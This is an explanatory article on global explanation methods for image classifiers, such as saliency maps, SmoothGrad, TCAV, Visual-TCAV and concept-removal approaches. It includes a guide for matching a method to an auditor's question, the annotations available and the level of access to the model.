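# Global explanation methods for image classifiers: the questions they answer and the inputs they need

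## What a global explanation of an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as kinds of animal, vehicle or disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Their developers adjust millions of numbers, called weights, until the output matches the labels on a large set of example images, rather than writing rules for recognising each class. The finished program can be accurate even if nobody knows which visual features its output depends on. Explanation methods are meant to identify those features. A global explanation summarises the classifier's behaviour over many images, usually all the images that it assigns to one class, whereas a local explanation accounts for its prediction on a single image.

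Soilis (2020), in *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*, a master's thesis from Delft, studied a classifier on two classes, ambulances and moving vans. The vehicles have similar colours and stand at similar angles, and differ mainly in details such as coloured stripes and emergency lights. Why the classifier labelled a particular image an ambulance is a local question, while what it uses to recognise ambulances in general is a global one. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, give a global question that an auditor might ask: does the ambulance label depend on the red cross and the flashing lights, or on something in the background, like blue sky? A classifier that depends on the sky could do well on test photographs from the same source as its training photographs and then fail on photographs taken at night.

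Local explanations do not easily combine into a global one. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, cite a well-known case in PASCAL VOC, an older image collection, where about 20% of the horse photographs used for training carried a watermark and classifiers came to rely on it. A random sample of ten of those photographs would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing no watermark. Even when a network relies on such a cue, the explanation of a given image may not show it.

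### From an image to class scores

A computer stores a colour image as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Inception-V3, the network that Soilis used for the vehicles, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so its input is a list of 268,203 numbers. Its output is one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Das and Rad, 2020) writes the classifier as a function $f:\mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^C$, with $d$ input numbers and $C$ classes.

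The network processes an image in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. The numbers that a layer produces for an image are its activations. An early example is the network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). It has five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, then a layer of 4,096 units and a final layer of 1,000 units, one for each class. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) treats a unit inside such a network as indicating that a feature, such as an edge or part of an object, is present somewhere in the image. Many global methods start from this interpretation, but training does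 not guarantee that a unit represents anything a person could name.

The gradient, the other quantity that matters, measures how much an output changes when the inputs change slightly. If the derivative of the ambulance score with respect to one input number is 3, raising that number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Back-propagation, which developers also use in training, computes the derivatives for all 268,203 inputs in one backward pass through the layers. It needs the network's weights, which users do not have if they can reach the classifier only through a web service.

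### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap of the pixels to which one prediction is most sensitive. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from the simplest possible classifier, a linear one, whose score for class $c$ on image $I$ is

$$S_c(I) = w_c^{T} I + b_c .$$

Here the size of each weight in $w_c$ directly gives the importance of the matching pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

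$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Each pixel has three colour values and so three derivatives, and the map shows the largest of their absolute values. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

Some evidence suggests that these maps highlight sensible parts of the image. Simonyan and colleagues converted theirs into boxes around objects and entered them in the 2013 localisation contest on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on image labels, without marked object locations. However, locating the object is not the same as showing what the classifier's score depends on. If a classifier relied on blue sky, a correct map would highlight the sky and do badly in that contest.

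Raw gradient maps also look noisy, with bright specks scattered over regions that seem irrelevant, because the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that a person could not tell apart. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed to average the fluctuations out. Their method makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map $M_c$ for every copy and takes the mean:

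$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c\!\left(x + \varepsilon_k\right), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

They recommended noise of 10–20% of the image's range of values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Soilis tried six noise levels and six numbers of copies, and found 5% noise and ten copies enough for the vehicle, fish and pedestrian images in the thesis. The settings evidently need checking on each new dataset.

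SmoothGrad's maps still contain some noise, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of it to the method itself. The noise that SmoothGrad adds to the image pushes some pixel values outside the range that a real image can have, which accounts for a noise share of up to 12.62%. A cleaner map is easier to read, but *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier work that many other maps can often explain the same classification equally well.

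### Why saliency maps cannot simply be averaged

Averaging local explanations, such as the saliency maps for every image labelled "ambulance", pixel by pixel gives a global explanation that is close to useless. Soilis points out that if pixel 200 is salient in one image and not in the next, we learn nothing about the classifier as a whole. That pixel may fall on an emergency light in one photograph, a windscreen in another and the sky in a third. The average only shows where in the frame the sensitive pixels tend to lie, which will probably be a blur in the middle because photographers tend to centre the vehicle.

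Grouping similar saliency maps instead of averaging them all has the same problem. Spectral Relevance Analysis, a 2019 method, sorts saliency maps into clusters. If a watermark appears in different corners of different images, Hinns and Martens expect the method to return a separate cluster for each position instead of a single cluster for the watermark.

The images lack a shared vocabulary. *CRAFT*, which presents a method for extracting concepts from a network, notes that heatmaps show "where" a model looks but not "what" the model detects there. In this literature, a concept is a visual property that a person can name, such as an object, a part, a colour or a texture. "Emergency light" means the same thing in every photograph, wherever the light is, so it can be counted and compared across images.

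Hinns and Martens tested a simple version of this repair. They use a segmentation model, a separate network that outlines the regions of an image matching a list of names, and compute the mean saliency inside each named region:

$$s(R) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p \in R} A_p,$$

where $R$ is the set of pixels in the region, $|R|$ is how many there are, and $A_p$ is the value of the saliency map at pixel $p$. They then average by name. For the test they took ImageNet photographs of horses and zebras, stamped a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra images, and trained a series of classifiers on data with different shares of stamped zebras. In one of the resulting tables "watermark" had a mean saliency of 0.0135, against 0.0051 for "mane" and 0.0013 for "hooves", even though the watermark moved about.

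The summary was also more sensitive to the watermark than accuracy was. The watermark stood out clearly in the summary once about 15% of the zebra images carried it, whereas accuracy on clean and on watermarked test images stayed much the same until the share passed 25%. This result is limited because the experimenters had replaced "neck" with "watermark" in the list of twelve names. With the original list, the segmentation model could not have labeled any region "watermark".

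The granularity of the concepts matters as much as which concepts are on the list. When Balayn and colleagues ran an automatic segmentation model on the vehicle photographs, it outlined an ambulance as a single region and labelled it a bus. Averaging over "bus" regions cannot show whether the classifier depends on the ambulance's stripe or its light. The researchers instead had people describe the salient regions with nouns and adjectives, which made it possible to ask the questions about ambulances and vans that later sections discuss.

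### Explaining a trained classifier or building an interpretable one

All of this assumes that the explanation comes after the classifier is built, which is called post-hoc explanation. The alternative is to design a classifier whose workings a person can follow. For instance, a concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from the image, then predicts the class from those concepts. If it labels an image an ambulance, a person can read directly from the computation which concept values it used.

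That is an advantage because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the classifier and can be wrong about it. How well the explanation matches the classifier is usually called fidelity. However, Balayn and colleagues note that converting an existing classifier into an interpretable one may be expensive and may reduce accuracy. An auditor also often has no say in how a classifier was built. The methods in the following sections all explain classifiers that are already trained.

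### Why no global explanation is complete

Taken literally, a global explanation would state the classifier's output for every possible input, which is how Wagner and colleagues define it. For a classifier with two input numbers, you can easily show this by colouring each point of a flat plot by its predicted class. For images, they call it "practically impossible". Inception-V3 takes 268,203 input numbers with 256 levels each, so it has about $10^{645{,}897}$ possible inputs, nearly all of them meaningless static.

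A short summary might still capture all of those outputs if the classifier were simple enough. But people want explanations to be both accurate and easy to understand, and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition that requires both. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that these conditions conflict. Let $K(f)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes the classifier $f$, and let $g$ be an explanation, a simpler function meant to imitate $f$. If $K(g) < K(f) - c$, for a constant $c$ that depends only on the programming language, then $f$ and $g$ disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ would not be the length of the shortest program for $f$.

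The theorem is sound but has little practical consequence, because a single disagreement among $10^{645{,}897}$ inputs could fall on a patch of static that no camera will ever produce. Rao also argues that the length of an accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of input variables, but the formula behind this is an upper limit, found by dividing the input space into a grid and listing a value for every cell. The matching lower limit in the same paper, when rearranged, grows only roughly in proportion to the number of variables. A trained network is already an exact description of itself, and at perhaps a hundred megabytes it is far shorter than the grid, but it doesn't work as an explanation because nobody can read it.

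Restricting the question can greatly change how hard it is to answer, sometimes in a surprising direction. One restricted question is which smallest set of input features settles the classifier's output, whatever values the other features take. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that for neural networks, this is computationally harder to answer for a single input than for all inputs together. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that when a finite set of stored examples stands in for all possible inputs, an algorithm can efficiently find some global explanations for any classifier, with guarantees, while the local versions remain hard to compute.

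These results suit tabular data better than photographs. The running example in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) is a loan application, where "income" means the same thing for every applicant, and where income and the debt-to-income ratio together may determine decisions that income alone does not. The corresponding features of an image are its pixels. A guaranteed minimal set of pixel positions would have the same problem as pixel 200, because the same position can show different things in different images.

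Practical methods for images therefore narrow the question in other ways, usually to one class, a sample of real photographs and a set of concepts. For the ambulance classifier, one could take a few hundred photographs that the network labels as ambulances and ask how often people find an emergency light or a coloured stripe in the regions that SmoothGrad marks, then ask the same about photographs it labels as moving vans. The answer covers only those photographs and the words that people chose for them, so it may not apply to an ambulance at night in heavy rain.

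## Stating the question and checking which inputs are available

People want to know different things about the same classifier. An auditor who suspects that an ambulance classifier relies on blue sky needs to test that suspicion, while a developer with no particular suspicion needs a list of features to investigate. No single method answers every question, and most methods need images, annotations or access that some users do not have. It therefore makes sense to write down the question and check which inputs are available before choosing a method.

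### Kinds of query

The simplest query names one concept. Soilis studied a classifier that labels pedestrians as male or female, and gave the example of whether it associates a bag with the female class. A user with no concept in mind can ask an open query, such as which features the classifier relies on when it labels someone female. The answer is a list of features, which may include some that nobody would have thought to test.

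Other questions combine concepts, such as whether the classifier associates a white bag together with long hair (white bag AND long hair) with the female class, or a white bag without long hair (white bag AND NOT long hair) with the male class. Testing bags and hair separately cannot answer these questions. For example, suppose a classifier outputs "female" for pedestrians with both features or neither, and equal numbers of pedestrians have both features, only the bag, only the hair and neither. Half of the people with a white bag get that label, and so do half of the people without one, so a test of the bag alone finds no association. Questions about absence are harder still, because a saliency map cannot highlight hair that is not in the image.

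A sufficiency query is about which parts of an image are enough on their own. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, blur everything in an image $x$ except a set $S$ of objects, and call the set sufficient for class $y$ if

$$f_y(x_S) \ge 0.95\, f_y(x),$$

where $f_y$ is the score for the class and $x_S$ is the blurred image. They keep only the minimal sets, meaning those that contain no smaller sufficient set. The 95% is a choice, and *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* uses 90%, with patches of similar pixels in place of objects.

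One photograph often has several minimal sets, and a class can have thousands, but a short list may still cover the class. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) examined four classifier behaviours and measured coverage, the share of images to which an explanation applies. With the best technique for erasing concepts, five or fewer explanations covered every image, and the next-best techniques needed ten or fewer. Most explanations applied to only a few images.

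Evidence that suffices for one class may not distinguish it from another, so contrasting two classes is a separate query. In an example from Vasu and colleagues, "wall and floor" is a minimal sufficient set for 35% of the images labelled living room and 32% of those labelled dining room. They address this with an ordered list of rules covering all classes, in which the first rule that fits an image decides its class. One rule assigns images with "window and table and chair" to dining room, and a later rule assigns remaining images with "window and sofa and rug" to living room.

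Some users care mainly about mistakes, for instance whether the classifier misses ambulances photographed at night. Searching for groups of images like this is called slice discovery, which *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes as finding coherent subsets of the data where a model fails systematically.

The remaining question is what would change the prediction, such as whether the classifier would label an ambulance a moving van if its stripe were removed. An altered image that gets a different label is a counterfactual. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) generates many counterfactuals, then uses one model to describe the changes in words and another to condense the descriptions into general rules. It then checks the rules by editing images.

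Some questions about a classifier fall outside this list. Paterakis and colleagues compiled a bank of 112 questions, including some about the data and the set-up of the analysis. For example, a decision-maker may want to know whether the data sources can be trusted in all operating conditions. Answering that requires records of how the images were collected, which a global explanation cannot replace.

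### Validation and exploration

Balayn and colleagues separate validation, in which a user tests a precise hypothesis, from exploration, in which the user has none. Both can involve combinations of concepts. An auditor may want to test whether the classifier uses the cross sign and the flashing light together, and exploration may return "orange stripe AND side window AND cross sign" for ambulances.

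Exploration is more likely to produce false findings. A hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs, and testing each pair with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 250 even if none of them mattered. A feature found through exploration is therefore only a hypothesis, and the user should validate it on images not used in the search.

### Association and cause

"Relies on" can mean two things, and Balayn and colleagues measure one of them, association, or how strongly a concept in the salient regions goes with the label that the classifier assigns. Soilis used Cramér's V, a standard measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). About 100 annotated images were enough to reliably recover concepts with a value of at least 0.4, but mistakes about concepts at 0.2 or below became more common with more images.

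A concept can be associated with a label without influencing the classifier. If most of the ambulances in a sample appear under a clear sky, the sky will be associated with the ambulance label even if the classifier does not use it. Looking only at salient regions reduces this problem but does not remove it, because saliency maps are noisy and a region can contain several concepts.

To find out whether a concept affects the score, one has to change the concept and leave the rest of the image alone. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, have a multimodal language model list the concepts in a photograph. A segmentation model outlines each concept, and an inpainting model, which fills a gap with plausible background, removes it. The effect of concept $k$ is the fall in the score of the class $\hat y$ that the classifier originally predicted:

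$$s_{x,k} = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(\tilde x_k),$$

where $\tilde x_k$ is the photograph without the concept. Averaging over many photographs gives a global result.

This is better evidence of influence than an association, but the numbers are easy to misread. One of the system's reports, on macaws, a class of parrots, lists "parrot", "avian" and "tropical bird" as the concepts the classifier relies on most, and says it relies much less on the beak or the eye. However, an outline of "parrot" presumably covers nearly the whole bird, and removing the bird will lower the score of almost any working classifier. The gap between "parrot" and the beak therefore reflects the size of the region more than which features the classifier uses. Russo and colleagues adjusted for size when they ranked concepts in a later experiment.

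Removal can also miss a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose that the flashing light and the red cross are each sufficient for a high ambulance score. Removing either one alone barely changes the score because the other remains, but removing both would lower it sharply. A user who gets a null result from removal should run a sufficiency test before concluding that the concept is irrelevant.

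### Images, annotations and access

A user's images may come with different amounts of information. Many questions are about the classes that the classifier assigns, so unlabelled images are enough to answer them. Questions about the classifier's mistakes require true class labels. Some methods also need example images of each concept, and others need object masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object.

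Annotation can take the most work. According to Balayn and colleagues, TCAV, which tests a concept the user defines through examples, needs 50 to 150 images per concept. If the user tests a combination of concepts, each of those images must show all of them, and such images may be impossible to find.

A global explanation method can start without any images. Carnemolla and colleagues have a language model write a description, a text-to-image model generate a picture from it, and the classifier score the picture. The language model then repeatedly revises the description to raise the score. The result is a list of words associated with high-scoring synthetic pictures. These words may not describe what drives the classifier on real photographs.

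There are three levels of access to a classifier. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients. Score access, which many web services offer, lets the user submit any image and read the class scores. Label-only access, which is all that some services offer, gives only the name of the predicted class. The user can still edit images and count how often the label changes, but this test is much less sensitive because it misses any change in probability that leaves the label the same, such as a drop from 0.95 to 0.60.

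The terms for what access a method needs can be misleading. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use "portability" for whether a method needs the model's internals. Soilis calls TCAV "model-agnostic", meaning it works on any trained network without retraining. But TCAV reads the activations of an intermediate layer, so someone outside the company that runs the classifier can't use it.

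Existing guides do not always cover the user's access to the model. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) gives a decision chart that starts with whether the user can modify the model and whether annotated concepts are available. For an existing model with annotated concepts, the chart then separates methods that relate concepts to classes from methods that relate them to internal units. Network Dissection, which belongs to the second group, matches units to concepts by comparing activations with masks. The chart has no branch for a user who can see only the model's scores.

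The survey behind it covers papers up to July 2023. Since then, vision-language models, which match images with text, have made annotation less of an obstacle. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses one called SigLIP to find images that show a concept and to locate the concept within them, so the user supplies only a phrase such as "blue sky". The explanation then depends on a second model, which also makes mistakes. Such models can represent "baldness" and "male" almost identically, and the method's correction for this overlap does not always work.

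### The 2020 complaint about limited queries

The complaint that global methods handle only simple queries comes from a comparison in Soilis's thesis. The comparison covers TCAV and three other global methods, and treats local methods as a single group. The other three are ACE, which groups similar image segments into candidate concepts; GIRP, which fits a decision tree to the contributions of image segments; and SEFA, which the thesis introduces and which has people describe the salient regions.

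The comparison has six criteria: local queries, global queries, complex queries about several things in an image, diversity of concepts (attributes such as colour as well as objects), convenience, and the expertise users need. Soilis rates TCAV and ACE as "limited" on complex queries. SEFA gets a "yes" on the first four criteria and ratings of average for convenience and low for the expertise needed.

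Soilis reports knowing of no existing method that could test whether two objects together go with a class. This conflicts with the comparison, where GIRP has an unqualified "yes" for complex queries, and with the accompanying text, which says that GIRP can handle whether a painting, a bed and a desk together point towards "bedroom". GIRP's weakness in the comparison is diversity, since its segments correspond to objects and not to attributes. It could combine a bag with a hat, but might not be able to tell a white bag from a black one. It is still true that the global methods of the time could not easily combine objects with their attributes. Balayn and colleagues (2021) write more carefully that existing methods "do not easily support" queries about several concepts.

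The ratings are also Soilis's own judgements, which the thesis supports with arguments but not by timing users to measure convenience or expertise. Some ratings could reasonably be different. For example, TCAV gets "low" for convenience because somebody must collect images of each concept, while SEFA gets "average" even though people must describe the salient regions of about a hundred images.

Newer comparisons have similar problems. Tokas and colleagues give their own method a tick in all five columns of their comparison table. They also mark ConceptSHAP, another concept-based method, as needing concept labels, whereas Poeta and colleagues list it among the methods that need none. Such tables are useful for finding candidate methods, but any entry that would decide the choice is worth checking against the paper that introduced the method.

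Since 2020 the gap has narrowed more for combinations than for absences. The rules of Vasu and colleagues combine objects freely and need only score access. But they use only objects that are present, so they cannot express "white bag AND NOT long hair". For that query, human descriptions of salient regions are still the most direct option in the table below.

### Choosing a method

| Method family | Queries | Images and annotations | Access |
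|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors, such as TCAV | One named concept | 50–150 example images per concept, plus images of the class | White-box |
| Grouping of image segments, such as ACE | Unknown concepts | Unlabelled images | White-box |
| Labelling of internal units, such as Network Dissection | What a unit responds to | Images with concept masks | White-box |
| Human descriptions of salient regions, such as SEFA and its successor SECA | Named or unknown concepts, combinations, absences, contrast (association only) | Unlabelled images, with people to describe about 100 of them | White-box if the saliency maps use gradients |
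| Decision trees over segments, such as GIRP | Combinations of objects | Unlabelled images and a segmentation model | Scores |
| Sufficient object sets, as in Vasu and colleagues | Sufficiency, combinations, contrast | Images with object masks, drawn by people or by a segmentation model | Scores |
| Hiding a named concept, as in Tokas and colleagues | One named concept (effect on the score) | Unlabelled images | Scores |
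| Proposing and removing concepts, as in Russo and colleagues | Unknown concepts (effect on the score) | Unlabelled images | Scores |
| Rules from counterfactual images, as in Zablocki and colleagues | What would change the prediction | Sample images | White-box, according to Carnemolla and colleagues |
| Slice discovery | Where the classifier fails | Images with true class labels | Assigned labels at least |
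| Search with generated images, as in Carnemolla and colleagues | Unknown concepts | None | Scores |

To choose from the table:

1. Write the query as one sentence that names the class, the concept if there is one, and the kind of photograph. Decide whether an association would be enough.
2. Cross out the rows that need more access than you have. This comes first because extra annotation only costs money, while a company may simply refuse to share its weights.
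3. Cross out the rows whose annotations you cannot afford.
4. Pick a remaining row that matches the query. If there is none, look for a weaker query that would still be useful.
5. Before running the method, write down which result would count as a "no".

### A worked choice: blue sky and ambulances

Suppose an outside auditor can submit photographs to a company's classifier and read the scores. The auditor has 300 unlabelled street photographs and wants to know whether blue sky matters for "ambulance". "Matters" suggests an effect, so it would be better to ask how much the ambulance score falls in daytime street photographs when the sky is no longer blue. This is a validation query about one named concept.

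Score access rules out TCAV, ACE and gradient-based saliency maps. Russo and colleagues' method would work, but it spends most of its effort proposing concepts, and the auditor already has one. Hiding a named concept is the best match. In the version by Tokas and colleagues, SigLIP picks the 50 images that best match the phrase and marks the matching patches in each. The software hides those patches, and the result is the average fall in the class probability:

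$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[M(x_i) - M(\tilde x_i)\right],$$

where $K$ is the number of images and $M$ is the classifier's probability for the class, first with the concept visible and then with it hidden.

The published evidence supports the general approach more than its automatic version. Tokas and colleagues measured how well rankings of concepts correlated with reference rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. On photographs of faces, their method scored between 0.42 and 0.62, and TCAV between 0.19 and 0.32. On everyday objects and scenes, which are closer to the auditor's photographs, their method scored only 0.26 to 0.34. The reference rankings came from masking concepts, which may favour a masking method, although the researchers ran a further experiment to address this.

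Two of the automatic steps suit this case badly. With only 300 photographs, the best 50 matches may include some with no blue sky, so the auditor should pick the right ones from the whole collection by hand, which would take perhaps half an hour. The masking rule is also a problem because it hides a patch only if its match with the phrase is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average for that image. This typically selects about 7% of the patches, but the sky can fill far more of a street photograph. If the sky covered a share $p$ of the image, and all its patches matched equally well and all the others equally badly, the sky patches would be $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the average. This falls below 1.5 once $p$ exceeds about 31%, and the rule would then hide nothing. It would be safer to outline the whole sky with a segmentation model that accepts text, such as the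 SAM 3 model that Russo and colleagues use.

The auditor must also decide how to edit the sky. Filling it with black might turn the scene into night, which tests something else. Recolouring it overcast grey keeps the sky but removes the blue that the query is about. Any large edit might lower the score, so the auditor should also recolour an equally large area of road or buildings in the same photographs as a control.

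Suppose 50 of the photographs show an ambulance under a blue sky, and the fall in probability varies across them with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average fall is then uncertain by about ±0.06. A fall of 0.03 would be indistinguishable from zero, while a fall of 0.15, with almost no fall for the control, would be good evidence that the blue matters. Tokas and colleagues also divide the average by the standard deviation, which lowers the scores of concepts with erratic results. The auditor should keep the original averages as well, since a large effect on a few photographs may be what the audit is meant to find.

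If the average change is close to zero, the vehicle's markings may have made up for the missing blue, so the auditor can blur everything except the sky and see whether the ambulance score stays high. Photographs of vans are also worth testing, because a blue sky might raise their ambulance scores without changing their labels. The auditor could then report, for example, that greying the sky lowered the ambulance probability by an average of 0.15 in 50 daytime photographs, compared with 0.02 for greying an equal area of road.

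## Testing whether a class depends on a concept the user names

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is the most widely used test for a named concept, and many later methods build on it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to answer questions such as whether a network's zebra score depends on stripes. The user defines the concept by supplying pictures of striped things, so the network's training data need not include a label for stripes. TCAV uses these pictures to compute a direction in the network's activation space, then measures whether a small step in that direction raises the zebra score.

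### How TCAV works

The user collects one set of images that show the concept and another set chosen at random, and runs both through the network up to some layer $l$. Each image $x$ becomes a list of activations, $f_l(x)$. The user trains a separate linear classifier to tell the concept activations from the random ones. Its boundary is a line if the layer has two activations per image, a plane if it has three, and so on. The concept activation vector, $v_C$, is the vector of length 1 at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the concept activations.

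The next step uses images of the class. Let $h_k$ be the remainder of the network, which turns the activations at layer $l$ into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity of an image is how fast that score rises as its activations move along the concept vector:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_k(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C .$$

The TCAV score is the share of class images $X_k$ with a positive sensitivity:

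$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

A score near 1 means a step towards the concept raises the class score for almost every image. A score near 0 means the step lowers the class score for almost every image, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

In a small example, a layer has two activations. Three striped images have activations (5, 4), (6, 5) and (7, 4), and three random images have (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The line that separates the two groups with the widest margin runs midway between (1, 1) and (5, 4), at right angles to the segment joining them. The direction from (1, 1) to (5, 4) is (4, 3), so the concept vector, scaled to unit length, is (0.8, 0.6). The gradients of the zebra score for four zebra photographs are (2, 1), (1, −1), (0.5, −1) and (3, 0). The photographs' sensitivities are therefore 2.2, 0.2, −0.2 and 2.4. Three of the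 four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even two random sets, so a high score may mean nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. With that many runs, even a small difference can pass the test. If the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the mean is only about 0.0045, so a mean of 0.52 would be highly significant even though it is barely above 0.5. The runs also normally share one set of concept images, so they do not show how much the result depends on that set.

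TCAV provides better evidence of influence than the associations in the previous section because it measures how the network's output responds to a change in its activations. However, there may be no real photograph that would produce the changed activations. The change is also tiny, so a positive sensitivity does not show that the network would stop labeling the animal a zebra if its stripes were removed.

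### What the original experiments found

Kim and colleagues tested GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two networks trained on ImageNet. For zebras they compared striped, dotted and zigzagged textures, and stripes consistently scored highest among the vectors that passed the significance test. Dots had also scored highly in one GoogLeNet layer, but those vectors failed the test. In many of these experiments, the researchers took the contrast images from the competing concepts instead of a random set. The resulting "relative vector" shows, for example, whether stripes matter more than dots.

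Other results were less welcome, such as a strong link between the concept "female" and the class "apron", although neither network had been trained on gender labels. For the class "dumbbell", 30 search-engine pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested. This agreed with earlier work in which a picture synthesised from a network showed an arm holding a dumbbell.

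Agreement with expectations is weak evidence that a method works, so Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment with an approximately known answer. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote the class name on each, and replaced some of the captions with random words. They trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions and tested them on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. All four still recognised cabs, and the TCAV score was higher for the picture than for the caption in all four. For cucumbers, networks trained with more wrong captions were more accurate without captions, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with accuracy.

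Fifty online workers then looked at saliency maps from two of the noise levels and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. They picked the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This result counts against saliency maps, but no one was asked to interpret TCAV scores under the same conditions.

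The medical experiment used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also had a fairly high score. The network often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2), and the aneurysm score suggested a possible reason. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would want the network to give that sign less weight. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the images or the network.

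### Choosing the images and the layer

The usual guideline of 50 to 150 images per concept is not a strict minimum. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) used 50 images per concept and ten random sets of 50. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) used 30 images per concept for concepts found through a search engine, 120 for textures from an existing collection and 200 for concepts generated with an image model. It also used 500 random images for the ImageNet networks.

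The choice of random images affects what the vector represents. Suppose the concept is the red cross on an ambulance, and the user compares ambulances that show a cross with random photographs. The linear classifier can separate the two sets by detecting vehicles, and the vector will then mostly represent "vehicle". Ambulances with no visible cross would make a better contrast. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise advises drawing both sets from a single class when the concept is a suspected spurious cue.

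Before computing any scores, the user should check the linear classifier's accuracy on images it was not trained on. With equal numbers of concept and random images, an accuracy near 50% means the vector represents nothing useful. In the original experiments, colours were easy to separate at every layer, but objects were easy to separate only at later layers. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, focused on vectors with at least 90% accuracy. High accuracy shows that the layer contains information about the concept, but the class score may not depend on that information.

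Later layers are usually the better choice, unless only linear steps remain between the layer and the class score. The gradient is then the same for every image, so every sensitivity has the same value and the score for a single vector can only be 0 or 1.

### The score ignores size

In the zebra example, a sensitivity of 0.2 counts as much as one of 2.4. De Santis and colleagues point out that "grass" and "dimples" could have the same TCAV score for golf balls even if one contributes far more to the prediction.

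They tested this with small networks trained on images of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, where 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images carried a letter tag ("C" for cucumber, "T" for taxi or "Z" for zebra). They then put the wrong tags on the test images to see whether the tag or the object determined the label. The networks misclassified zebras with a "C" tag more often as the share of tagged training images grew, yet the TCAV score for that tag was almost the same at 25%, 75% and 100%. The scores for the objects were also similar in all the networks except the one trained only on tagged images. That is reasonable for a measure of whether a class depends on a concept, since those four networks still recognised at least 95% of the untagged objects. A user who wants to know how much the tag matters needs a different measure.

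Visual-TCAV, the repair that De Santis and colleagues propose, works on convolutional layers, where each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. It takes the mean activations of the concept images minus those of the random images, and averages this difference over positions to get one weight $p_k$ per feature map. Adding up an image's feature maps with these weights gives a concept map, $M$, which shows where the network detects the concept. A technique called integrated gradients then measures how much each activation contributes to the class score, by following the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. With these contributions written as $G$, the concept's share for one image is

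$$\mathrm{Attr} = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} \sum_k p_k\, G_{k,ij},$$

where $i,j$ is a position in the grid, and where $M$, $p_k$ and $G$ have all been rescaled and stripped of negative values. The average over many images of a class is a global explanation.

In the tag experiment, these averages followed the networks' accuracy much more closely than the TCAV scores did. They were also close to zero for the "Z" tag in the network trained only on tagged images, which turned out to label anything without a "C" or "T" as a zebra. The concept map also lets the user check whether the "stripes" vector responds to stripes. But for networks with more than two classes, the method discards negative contributions, so it cannot show that a concept counts against a class. For concepts that appear in only some images, De Santis and colleagues averaged over the images that contain them, so the result does not reflect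 how often the concept matters.

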